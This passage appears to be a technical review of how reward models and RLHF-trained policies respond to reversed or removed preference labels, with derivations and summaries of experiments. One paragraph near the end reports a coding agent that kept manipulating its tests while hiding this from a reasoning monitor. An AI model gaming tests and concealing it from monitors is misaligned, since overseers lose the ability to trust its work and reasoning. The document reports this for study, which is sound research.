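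The median is also strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. A rater whose preferred position is to the right of the median can move it only by reporting a position to its left, which moves the median further from what the rater wants. With several features, a developer can take the median of each separately, but this coordinatewise median may violate Pareto optimality. Suppose three raters want the feature values $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and judge other values by their Euclidean distance from these. The coordinatewise median is $(0,0,0)$, but all three raters prefer $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. If the three numbers are the probabilities of the only three possible answers, $(0,0,0)$ is also not a valid policy, because its probabilities don't sum to 1.

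### The rules compared

In the table, a rule is continuous if a small share of raters can cause only a small change in the policy. It satisfies Pareto if, whenever all raters prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as much probability. Maximal lotteries and random dictatorship give the less preferred answer zero probability. The Bradley-Terry rows assume complete comparisons, a finite best fit, $\beta > 0$ and a uniform reference. A dagger marks a published theorem that this section reports without a full proof. The other entries follow from the arguments and examples above.

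| Rule and setting | Continuous | Condorcet | Pareto | Monotone | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two answers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Borda or Bradley-Terry, free rewards | Yes | No | Yes | Yes† | No |
| Bradley-Terry, linear rewards | Yes | No | No† | No | No |
| Maximal lotteries, three or more answers | No | Yes | Yes | No | No† |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
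| Median on a line | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinatewise median, three features | No | Not compared | No | Yes | Not compared |

A large reward model falls between the two Bradley-Terry rows because it is far more flexible than a linear model but still can't score every possible answer independently. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the violations of Pareto optimality extend to transformers of any fixed architecture, the kind of network behind current language models, if their parameters are suitably bounded.

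## How far does a reward model move when some judgments are reversed?

Bradley-Terry rewards change continuously with the raters' judgments, but the size of the change depends heavily on how the raters were divided. For a single pair, the fitted reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer A, so the same change in $p$ moves the gap most near unanimity. If one rater in a hundred switches to A, the gap grows by 0.04 when $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and by 0.70 when $p$ rises from 0.98 to 0.99. The slope is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at an even split, 11 at $p = 0.9$ and 101 at $p = 0.99$. When all raters agree, the fitted gap is infinite.

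The gap can move a lot even when 98 per cent of the group already agrees, because it measures odds. When two dissenters in a hundred become one, the odds of a rater preferring B roughly halve, though the group's overall opinion has hardly changed. This need not matter much for the pair itself, because a policy with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference turns the gap back into $p$. It matters more when the developer uses the same scores to compare answers that nobody has compared directly.

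### The effect of one reversal

A real reward model scores all answers with shared parameters, so reversing one judgment can move many scores. Statisticians estimate the effect with an influence function, which multiplies the inverse of the loss's curvature by the change in its gradient. Suppose the parameters $\theta$ minimise the average loss over $N$ comparisons, and let $\Delta_i$ be the fitted gap between the winner and the loser of comparison $i$. Before we divide by $N$, this comparison contributes $-\sigma(-\Delta_i)\nabla\Delta_i$ to the gradient. After a label flip it contributes $\sigma(\Delta_i)\nabla\Delta_i$. Since $\sigma(\Delta_i) + \sigma(-\Delta_i) = 1$, the difference is exactly $\nabla\Delta_i$, and the parameters move by about

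$$\delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\Delta_i,$$

where $H$ is again the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The gap $s$ between any other two answers then changes by about $-\frac1N \nabla s^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\Delta_i$. This is large if the two pairs differ in similar ways and few other comparisons bear on that difference.

For a single pair, $H = p(1-p)$, so the formula gives a change of $-1/(Np(1-p))$. With 100 raters and an even split, this is $-0.04$, which is correct to two decimal places. When 99 of 100 raters prefer A and one of them switches, the formula gives $-1.01$, but the true change is $-0.70$, because the curvature $H$ increases as $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

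Flipping a label changes the gradient by $\nabla\Delta_i$, however confident the model was about the pair. Removing the comparison changes it by $\sigma(-\Delta_i)\nabla\Delta_i$. If the model scores the winner 3 points higher ($\Delta_i = 3$), flipping the label therefore has about 21 times the effect of removing the comparison. If the model scores the two answers equally, flipping has twice the effect.

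In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to reward models built on Llama-3-8B. The models had 42 million trainable parameters, so $H$ would have had nearly two quadrillion entries. They approximated its inverse and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. The theory assumes a strictly convex loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. For a large reward model, the method is therefore better for ranking comparisons by influence than for predicting exactly how far a score will move.

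### What regularisation buys

Developers can make the fit more stable by penalising large scores. For a single pair, they add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$ to the average loss. The minimum then satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda\Delta = p$, and the slope of $\Delta$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(\sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta) + \lambda)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. The table shows the fitted gap with and without a small penalty.

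| Share preferring A | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 2.95 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.14 |
| 1.00 | Infinite | 3.36 |

The penalty has almost no effect when raters are close to evenly split. When the majority's share rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the reward gap grows by 0.19 with the penalty, compared with 0.70 without it. The penalty also keeps the gap finite when the panel is unanimous.

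Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, proved a guarantee of this kind for many answers at once. They allow graded comparisons, in which a rater says how much better one answer is, up to a maximum of $r_{\max}$. They also assume in advance that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, which amounts to adding $\sum_a \theta_a^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the loss. If somebody adds, removes or changes one comparison, the whole list of scores then moves by at most

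$$4\sqrt2\; r_{\max}\,\sigma^2$$

in Euclidean distance. The reason is that one bounded comparison can change the gradient only by a bounded amount, while the penalty makes the loss curve upwards by at least $1/\sigma^2$ in every direction. Both conditions are necessary. The bound grows without limit as $\sigma^2$ does, and the theorem fails for models in which a single comparison can be arbitrarily strong.

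With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, one comparison can move the scores by at most 0.057. This limit applies to each comparison, so a rater who reverses several judgments could move the scores further. However, Fageot and colleagues show that an answer's score can't exceed $2r_{\max}\sigma^2$ times the number of other answers it has been compared with. With those values, an answer that raters have compared with ten others can score at most 0.2, even if it won every time. Strong regularisation therefore keeps the model from learning strong preferences until it has a lot of data. But in simulations with 500 alternatives, light regularisation recovered the true scores slightly more accurately than no regularisation.

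### Preferences that nobody recorded

Suppose the raters of the short story never compare blunt feedback (A) with gentle feedback (B), but compare each with an insult (C). If 99 per cent prefer A to C and 98 per cent prefer B to C, the fitted rewards for A and B exceed C's by 4.60 and 3.89. A leads B by 0.70, so the model predicts that 67 per cent of raters would prefer A to B. If one rater in a hundred switches from preferring A to preferring C, both shares are 98 per cent and the prediction falls to 50 per cent.

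Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analysed this effect. If $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})},$$

with $p_{kj}$ held fixed. The ratio is large when raters nearly all agree about $i$ and $k$ but the prediction for $i$ and $j$ is close to even. In the example it is about 22. They proved that it has no upper limit, and that this holds for any smooth model in which the probability depends only on the difference in scores and runs from 0 to 1. So replacing the sigmoid with another curve of the same general shape wouldn't help.

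The worst figures arise only when the shares are close to 0 or 1. Xu and Kankanhalli derived a formula for the fraction of the square of possible values of $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$ where the ratio exceeds a given level. The ratio is above 2 in about 7 per cent of the square and above 10 in only 0.3 per cent. But real comparisons don't spread evenly over the square, and a dataset that pairs acceptable answers with obviously terrible ones will have many shares close to 0 or 1.

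They describe a trade-off in which developers can either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strong preferences. Regularisation weakens them. In the example, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ on each answer's lead over C lowers the initial prediction from 67 to 55 per cent, and one rater's change of mind then moves the prediction by 5 points instead of 17.

To see whether trained language models behave in this way, Xu and Kankanhalli made datasets of preferences about dogs, cats and birds and used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99 per cent of comparisons. They varied the second animal's share of wins against the third from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, and never compared the first with the third. They trained three models on each dataset and asked each model for its preference 200 times. The formula predicts that when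 the second animal's share against the third rises from 0 to 5 per cent, the first animal's share against the third should rise from 0 to 84 per cent. The trained models' preferences did swing from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent after fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the formula predicted, so developers can't yet rely on it to locate these swings. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the language model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation explain the mismatch.

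### Random flips

Experiments on real preference data start with labels that are already noisy. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgments about helpful and harmless replies. They trained ten reward models on this dataset and used them to score both answers in each training pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the answer that the rater had rejected scored higher on average across the models.

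They then took the fifth of the data with the lowest average gaps. Models trained only on parts of this fifth did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing the labels improved them. So flipping labels can also improve a reward model, at least as measured on that validation set. But the researchers had used GPT-4 to clean the set, so a better score partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4. Some of the labels they call incorrect may be the honest judgments of a minority.

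In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), Shen, Sharma and Qin randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance hardly suffers until 30 to 40 per cent of labels are wrong. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which the model scores the chosen answer higher. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the models kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy. At the lower end of that range, a model that started at 70 per cent accuracy would fall to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

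Shen and colleagues also found the reason for the apparent robustness. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, but most stayed on the same side. This is expected, because random mistakes on fewer than half of the labels shrink a majority's lead without reversing it. Measured in log-odds, strong preferences shrink the most. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a 60–40 preference keeps 80 per cent of its strength, while a 99–1 preference keeps only 46 per cent.

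*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. Wu flipped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and tested the resulting reward models on 8,552 untouched pairs. At each level, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) with five random seeds and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) with three. Wu measured accuracy and the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one, on average.

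Wu estimates that the reward margin halves when 16.3 per cent of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma. If a model could set each answer's score independently, flipping 25 per cent would always be enough. Pairs on which 90 per cent of raters agree would need about 19 per cent, and pairs with 99 per cent agreement about 8. Gemma's figure is above the 25 per cent limit, so the details of training must matter too. Both estimates come from a smooth curve fitted to five flip rates, and that curve doesn't reach zero at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. It's safer to conclude that the margin halves when between a sixth and a third of labels are flipped than to rely on either figure.

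DeBERTa's accuracy, by contrast, fell by 0.9 points with 10 per cent of judgments flipped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent, before dropping to chance at 50 per cent. But with 10 per cent flipped, the model also ranked the answers differently from the model trained without flips on 11.3 per cent of test pairs. Together, these figures imply that about 6.1 per cent of pairs changed from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right, though some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs. With 30 per cent flipped, the corresponding shares are 12.5 and 8 per cent. The fall in accuracy is only the difference between the two shares, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone misses most of the changes.

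The scores also depended more on length as more labels were flipped. The correlation between an answer's reward and its length was 0.16 for the DeBERTa model trained on unflipped labels and 0.29 for the one trained with 30 per cent flipped. At 50 per cent, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, although longer answers were no more likely to be labelled as better.

Flips on this scale can happen by accident and go unnoticed. Wu recounts that a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of all examples, and that people discovered it only months after release. Raters don't reliably notice reversals of their own judgments either. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of replies in 20 trials each, and in 4 of those trials showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object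 in 91 per cent of these swaps, and many explained why the rejected reply was better.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Wu also selected 30 per cent of labels to flip by reward margin, reversing either the pairs with the largest margins ("easy" pairs) or those with the smallest ("hard" pairs). Flipping the easy pairs left the reward signal largely intact in both architectures, while flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's preference changed on 23 per cent of test pairs after the easy flips and 40 per cent after the hard flips, compared with 20 per cent after the same number of random flips.

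It's surprising that the hard pairs did more damage. In the influence formula, each flip moves the parameters along $-\nabla\Delta_i$, and the pairs with the largest margins best match what the model has learned, so reversing them should hurt most. Wang and colleagues' results on the same dataset also suggest the opposite, because reversing the pairs with the lowest average gaps helped, although they trained on those pairs alone. Equal numbers of flips can do very different amounts of harm, but which flips do more is less certain until somebody repeats Wu's comparison.

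*When Human Preferences Flip* (December 2025) describes an experiment in which features of each pair of answers, such as their lengths, determined whether its label flipped. Xu, Ye and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, with DPO and measured the accuracy of the reward that DPO implicitly learns. On HH_Golden, a dataset where the better answer is usually obvious, accuracy fell as follows.

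| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the experiment | 98.9% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy if the model copies the flipping rule | 98.9% | 89% | 79% | 70% | 60% |

The last row is a simple calculation that assumes the model learns which kinds of pairs have reversed labels and gives the reversed answer on test pairs of the same kinds. The measured accuracies are all within 5 points of the calculated ones. Random flips mostly make a model less confident because they contain no rule to learn, but a model can learn a pattern of flips as if it were a real preference and apply it to new questions.

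On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 68.2 per cent with no judgments reversed to 51.9 per cent with 40 per cent reversed. Part of that drop may have another cause. Before reversing any judgments, Xu and colleagues removed the roughly 30 per cent of training pairs that had nearly equal scores, but they kept those pairs in the condition with no reversals. Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each lost about 9 points as the share of reversed judgments rose from 20 to 40 per cent.

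The clearest comparison of random and patterned flips comes from October 2026 simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026). The simulations generated comparisons from a known linear reward, flipped 10 to 40 per cent of them, and measured the angle between the fitted and true directions of preference. The angle was 0.15 with correct labels. With the DPO loss, it averaged 0.38 when the flips were random and 0.59 when they depended on a feature irrelevant to the true preference. The total error relative to the true reward was nearly the same, at 0.63 for random flips and 0.67 for patterned ones. In the random case, much of the error came from scores that were too small, which a developer can correct by rescaling. Rescaling doesn't correct the error from patterned flips, because they change what the reward favours.

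Luo and colleagues tested only random flips on a language model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. Another reward model judged its replies against those of a model trained on the original labels, and preferred them 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5 per cent of the time with 10, 20 and 30 per cent flips. (Their own loss function, which gives suspicious labels less weight, avoided the decline.)

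### Why flips on close calls cannot be undone

If a model has learned its raters' preferences well, it might seem possible to find the flipped labels afterwards and turn them back. Luo and colleagues proved that this often fails, even for someone who knows the true rewards exactly. Suppose each label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped, and there is one judgment per pair. If the true gap is $d$, the best possible guess about whether somebody flipped the label is wrong with probability

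$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The share of raters in the minority is how often the best guess at a rater's preference will be wrong. When 60 per cent prefer A, a label for B may come from one of the 40 per cent who prefer B or from a flipped vote for A, and the best guess is wrong 40 per cent of the time. When 99 per cent prefer A, it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

Flips are normally rarer than this, which makes them even harder to detect on close pairs. If 10 per cent of labels flip, a vote for B on the 60–40 pair has a 14 per cent chance of being a flipped vote for A. The best guess is always that the vote is genuine, so nobody would catch a flip from A to B.

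Recovering every flip in a dataset of $n$ comparisons requires gaps of around $\log n$. For the 19,852 comparisons in the language-model experiment, this is 9.9, so no more than one rater in 20,000 would disagree about any pair. Luo and colleagues also proved that if a fixed share of pairs have gaps below some constant, the chance of recovering all the flips tends to zero as the dataset grows. In the language-model experiment, their method flagged about 30 per cent of the flipped labels, and at best half of the labels it flagged were flipped.

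The theorem assumes a single judgment per pair. Asking more raters about the same pair shows how divided people are and makes a few wrong labels matter less. The theorem also implies that a developer who "corrects" unexpected labels on close questions will reverse many honest minority judgments.

### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Public leaderboards use the same mathematics. On Chatbot Arena, users compare replies from two language models without knowing which models wrote them, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives each model a score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that deleting as few as 0.003 per cent of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model ranked first.

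Trying every small set of votes would take far too long, so they used the influence approximation to pick the votes whose removal should most reduce the leader's advantage. They then deleted these votes and refitted all the scores exactly, so every change of ranking they report is real. But the search may miss some sets of votes, so rankings could be more fragile than they found. On about 50,000 votes, the search took under three minutes on a laptop. It could choose votes about any pair of models, which matters because the order of the top two can depend on how each did against a third, as with A, B and the insult.

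The deleted votes are a worst-case selection, and losing three random votes in 100,000 would almost never matter. The scores also barely moved. First place changed because the leading models were nearly tied, so the result matters mainly for a developer who always picks the top-scoring option.

Rankings from MT-bench, another source of comparisons, were notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is because its designers chose the prompts carefully and used expert raters. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference. Since reversing a vote between two evenly matched models has twice the effect of deleting it, about half as many reversals as deletions should be enough to change the leader.

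### Why random flips understate a change of opinion

Random flips partly cancel each other out. If 1,000 labels flip at random on questions where 60 per cent of raters prefer A, about 600 votes for A become votes for B and 400 go the other way, so A loses a net 200 votes. On evenly split questions the expected loss is zero, though chance typically produces a net change of about 30 votes in one direction or the other. If 1,000 raters instead change their minds from A to B, A loses 1,000 votes because no changes in the other direction offset them.

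Random flips also spread over every topic, but people usually change their minds about one kind of question. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern the earlier question about combining two medicines, with 600 raters preferring answer A, which gives doses, and 400 preferring answer B, which declines. If 200 raters switch from A to B, changing 0.2 per cent of the dataset, A's share drops from 60 to 40 per cent and the fitted gap goes from $+0.41$ to $-0.41$. If a developer instead flips 30 per cent of all labels at random, A's expected share on this question is still 54 per cent and A keeps the higher score.

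The calculation treats the medical question in isolation. In a real reward model, the other 99,000 comparisons may keep that question's scores from moving if many of them also involve a choice between answering and referring the user elsewhere. The shift may also spread to related questions. In the influence formula, flips on similar questions have similar gradients, so their effects add up, while the gradients of random flips point in many different directions.

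The experiments differ in how well they represent such a shift.

| Experiment | Which labels the researchers reversed | Concentrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Random, on four datasets | No |
| Wu, main experiment | Random, 10–50% | No |
| Luo and colleagues, language model | Random, 10–30% | No |
| Wu, targeted flips | The 30% of pairs with the largest or smallest margins | By difficulty |
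| Xu and colleagues | Pairs with certain features, such as length, 10–40% | By features |
| Luo and colleagues, simulations | Pairs with a feature irrelevant to the true preference, 10–40% | By features |
| Min and colleagues | Labels changed to favour longer (6.6%) or more flattering (4.2%) answers | By features, in one direction |
| Xu and Kankanhalli | The share of wins for one animal over another | On one question, in artificial data |

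The experiment by Min and colleagues most resembles a real change in taste, because it reversed a small share of 15,000 labels, all in the same direction. But it was designed to find the reversed labels, not to measure how far the rewards moved. Influence functions found those labels better than GPT-4o and several other methods. Xu and Kankanhalli measured how far rewards moved after a shift on one question, but that question was about favourite animals. None of these experiments reverses a small share of judgments on one topic in a real preference dataset and measures the rewards on that topic and on others.

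The usual accuracy test would probably not reveal such a shift. In the medical example, suppose the held-out comparisons were made before the 200 raters changed their minds and cover the same mix of topics. The reward model now scores A's opponent higher on every medical pair, so its accuracy on those pairs falls from 60 to 40 per cent. They make up 1 per cent of the test, so overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points.

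## How does a small change in reward become a large change in behaviour?

After fitting rewards, the developer still has to turn them into a policy, and this step can greatly enlarge a small change. Suppose answers A and B score 0.501 and 0.500. A model that always gives the top-scoring answer gives A every time, but if A's score falls by 0.002, it gives B every time. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analysed this effect for language models, which write their answers one token at a time. (This is a different Xu from the two in the previous section.)

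### Where the best policy jumps

Xu treats writing as a series of choices. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for adding it. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward that comes $k$ tokens later count $\gamma^k$ times as much. The optimal value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the model can still expect if it writes $a$ next. It satisfies the Bellman equation

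$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding $a$.

These values change smoothly. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the discounted total changes by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots$, so each optimal value changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, changing each reward by at most 0.01 changes each value by at most 0.1.

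The set of best tokens is less stable. A token whose value is well below the best can't become the best after a small enough change. But if two tokens tie for best, even the smallest change can remove one of them from the set. Xu proves that a policy that always picks a single best token is discontinuous wherever there is such a tie. The proof chooses the new values first and then finds rewards that produce them:

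1. Suppose tokens $a_1$ and $a_2$ tie for best in state $s_0$, and the policy picks $a_1$.
2. Raise the value of $a_2$ in that state by a small $\varepsilon$, and leave the values of the tokens it tied with unchanged. Now $a_2$ is the only best token.
3. Rearrange the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce these values: $R_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}Q_\varepsilon(s',a')$.
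4. The first term has changed by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the new rewards are within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the old ones.
5. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the rewards approach the original ones. But the policy picks $a_2$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, and $a_1$ when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero.

Choosing at random among the tied tokens doesn't remove the jump. If $m$ tokens tie, each has probability $1/m$, and after the change one of them has probability 1. The policy moves by $(m-1)/m$ in total variation, which is 0.5 for two tokens and 0.9 for ten.

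The jump barely changes the reward the model earns, because the old and new choices were tied. A developer who monitors only the average reward would therefore see nothing unusual.

Xu expects ties to be common when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, because all correct solutions then earn the same reward. A reward model fitted to comparisons rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but a near-tie, such as the scores of 0.501 and 0.500 above, is enough for a small change in reward to cause a large change in behaviour.

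Developers can also use ties deliberately. In a case that Xu takes from Aggarwal and Welleck, the model earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 for each token by which its reply missed a length given in the prompt. This penalty separated correct solutions that would otherwise have tied, and the model learned to control its length without becoming less accurate. (The penalty isn't negligible, since a reply that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3.)

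### What regularisation guarantees

The remedy Xu analyses is entropy regularisation, which gives the model a training bonus for spreading probability over several tokens. If the bonus has strength $\alpha$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q_\alpha(s,b)/\alpha}},$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is the optimal value with future bonuses included. These values also move by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The exponential formula then moves the policy by at most $1/(2\alpha)$ times the largest change in value, so

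$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi') \le \frac{\delta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

When $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, changing the rewards by 0.01 can change the next-token probabilities by up to 0.5.

This bound applies to one token at a time, and small changes can add up over a reply. If the distribution moves by 0.01 at each of 100 tokens, up to 63 per cent of complete replies could differ. The bound also becomes infinite if the developer doesn't discount later rewards ($\gamma = 1$).

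Both problems disappear if we treat the whole reply as a single action. Then $\gamma$ is 0, $\delta$ is the largest change in any reply's total reward, and the distribution over complete replies moves by at most $\delta/(2\alpha)$. The same bound holds for a KL penalty, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The reference policy doesn't affect the bound, because it only adds a fixed amount, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to each reply's score.

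Regularisation makes the policy less decisive. To guarantee that a reward change of 0.01 moves the policy by no more than 0.01, a developer needs $\alpha = 0.5$. If there are two possible answers and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the policy then gives that answer 73 per cent of the time, whereas an unregularised model would always give it.

Many poor alternatives make this worse. Suppose one good answer scores 1 and 1,000 bad ones score 0. The good answer gets 96 per cent of the probability with $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 13 per cent with $\alpha = 0.2$. A KL penalty does less damage if the reference policy already gives the bad answers very little probability. Xu also warns that a less decisive policy may fabricate more when the reward model scores fabrications almost as highly as the truth.

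Strong KL penalties also have drawbacks in practice. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that raising the penalty to 0.04 in GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group of answers, delayed a collapse in training but substantially lowered accuracy on mathematics.

### How beta sets the slope

For the short story, with a uniform reference and a reward model that fits the raters' split exactly, the earlier formula for the trained policy gives blunt feedback (A) the probability

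$$\pi(A) = \frac{p^{1/\beta}}{p^{1/\beta} + (1-p)^{1/\beta}}.$$

The slope with respect to $p$ is $\pi(A)\,\pi(B)/(\beta\,p(1-p))$. At an even split, both products are 1/4, so the slope is $1/\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Slope at $p = 0.5$ | Probability of A as $p$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51 | Change when one of 1,001 raters tips the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.01 |
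| 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Almost 0 to almost 1 | 0.76 |

The general bound is nearly exact here. As $p$ goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the reward gap goes from $-0.04$ to $+0.04$. Only the gap matters, so we can treat this as A's reward rising by 0.04 and B's falling by 0.04. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is $0.04/(2 \times 0.1) = 0.2$, and the actual change is 0.197.

Regularised training is therefore continuous but can be very steep. With $\beta = 0.001$, a single rater on a panel of 1,001 can shift three quarters of the probability from one answer to the other. The policy is this steep only when raters are almost evenly split. With $\beta = 0.1$, a fall in $p$ from 0.90 to 0.88 changes the probability of A by less than one in 100 million.

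The position of the steep part depends on the reference policy, so it isn't always at an even split. If the reference model gives A only once in 1,000 replies and $\beta$ is 0.1, two thirds of raters must prefer A before the trained model gives it more often than B. In that case, a one-point shift in opinion has its largest effect around $p = 0.67$ and hardly any at $p = 0.5$.

A stronger penalty doesn't make the policy smoother everywhere. With $\beta = 2$ and a uniform reference, the slope of the probability of A against the share of raters who prefer A is only 0.5 at an even split, but it grows without limit near unanimity. If that share rises from 0 to 1 per cent, the probability of A rises from 0 to 9 per cent. The bound still holds, because the fitted reward gap changes by an infinite amount. A reward model that penalises large scores would keep that change finite.

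Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so two developers' published coefficients don't show which of their models responds more steeply to its raters.

### Experiments with slightly different rewards

Xu also tested how sensitive training is in practice, using a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a model with 72 billion parameters that handles images and text. Training used prompts about safety, prompts about human values and general prompts, each with its own reward model. Xu trained three versions:

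- Model 1 was the baseline.
- Model 2 used the same data and mixture, but with a slightly modified safety reward model.
- Model 3 used the same reward models as Model 1, but without about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both changes led to large differences from Model 1 on safety and human-values benchmarks unlike the training data. Model 2 showed these differences on many benchmarks, although only one of the three reward models had changed.

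This fits the theory but is weak evidence for a jump. Xu doesn't say how far the modified reward model's scores moved, so we can't compare the change in behaviour with the change in reward. Testing for a jump would also require a series of smaller and smaller changes, but Xu made only one change of each kind. There were only 200 prompts, but they weren't typical, because they lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe requests, where a model has the most to learn about when to refuse.

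Even without exact ties, the training settings would also have made the policy sensitive to small differences in reward. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and the training standardised rewards within groups of eight answers, which can turn a tiny gap into a large one. Xu reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences could have appeared between two runs of Model 1.

Xu also interprets several published cases of reward hacking as jumps. In one, Baker and colleagues trained a coding agent with a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent kept manipulating the tests but no longer revealed this in its reasoning. Xu acknowledges that the size of this change in reward is unknown. If it was large, a large change in behaviour would be no surprise. Xu also lists the lack of systematic empirical tests among the paper's limitations.

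### The same reward, different models

Repeated training runs on an unchanged reward can produce very different behaviour. Feng, Goodman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to combine four numbers into a target number (*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, 2026). They first taught it to admit when an attempt had failed. They then used GRPO with a reward for correct solutions only and no KL penalty, and repeated this 20 times with different random seeds. The models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures.

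Much smaller differences had similar effects. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of examples, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic but changes the rounding errors. Across six such settings, the share of failures the models admitted ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. Repeating a run with identical settings gave exactly the same result. They also ran eight tests in which they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random sampling. In the most variable test, the resulting models admitted between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures.

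Xu's theory suggests that small chance differences in training could determine whether a model admitted failure, because a wrong answer received no reward either way. Feng and colleagues found the same variability in how often models used a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether to use it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. With a marker in the prompt to determine this, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

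A KL penalty reduced the variation, as the theory predicts. Feng and colleagues applied a penalty of strength 0.04 to wrong answers in the correct format. The standard deviation of the share of failures that the models admitted fell from 0.19 to 0.09 across 20 runs, though the models also solved fewer problems. Slower learning explains part of this drop, since the unpenalised models had a standard deviation of only 0.14 when they solved the same number of problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.28 to 0.09.

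These experiments used an automatic check of correctness instead of human ratings, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread. The effect should be weaker for behaviour that raters judge directly, because the reward distinguishes between the alternatives. It could still be strong when raters find the alternatives nearly equal, and for habits that raters were never asked about.

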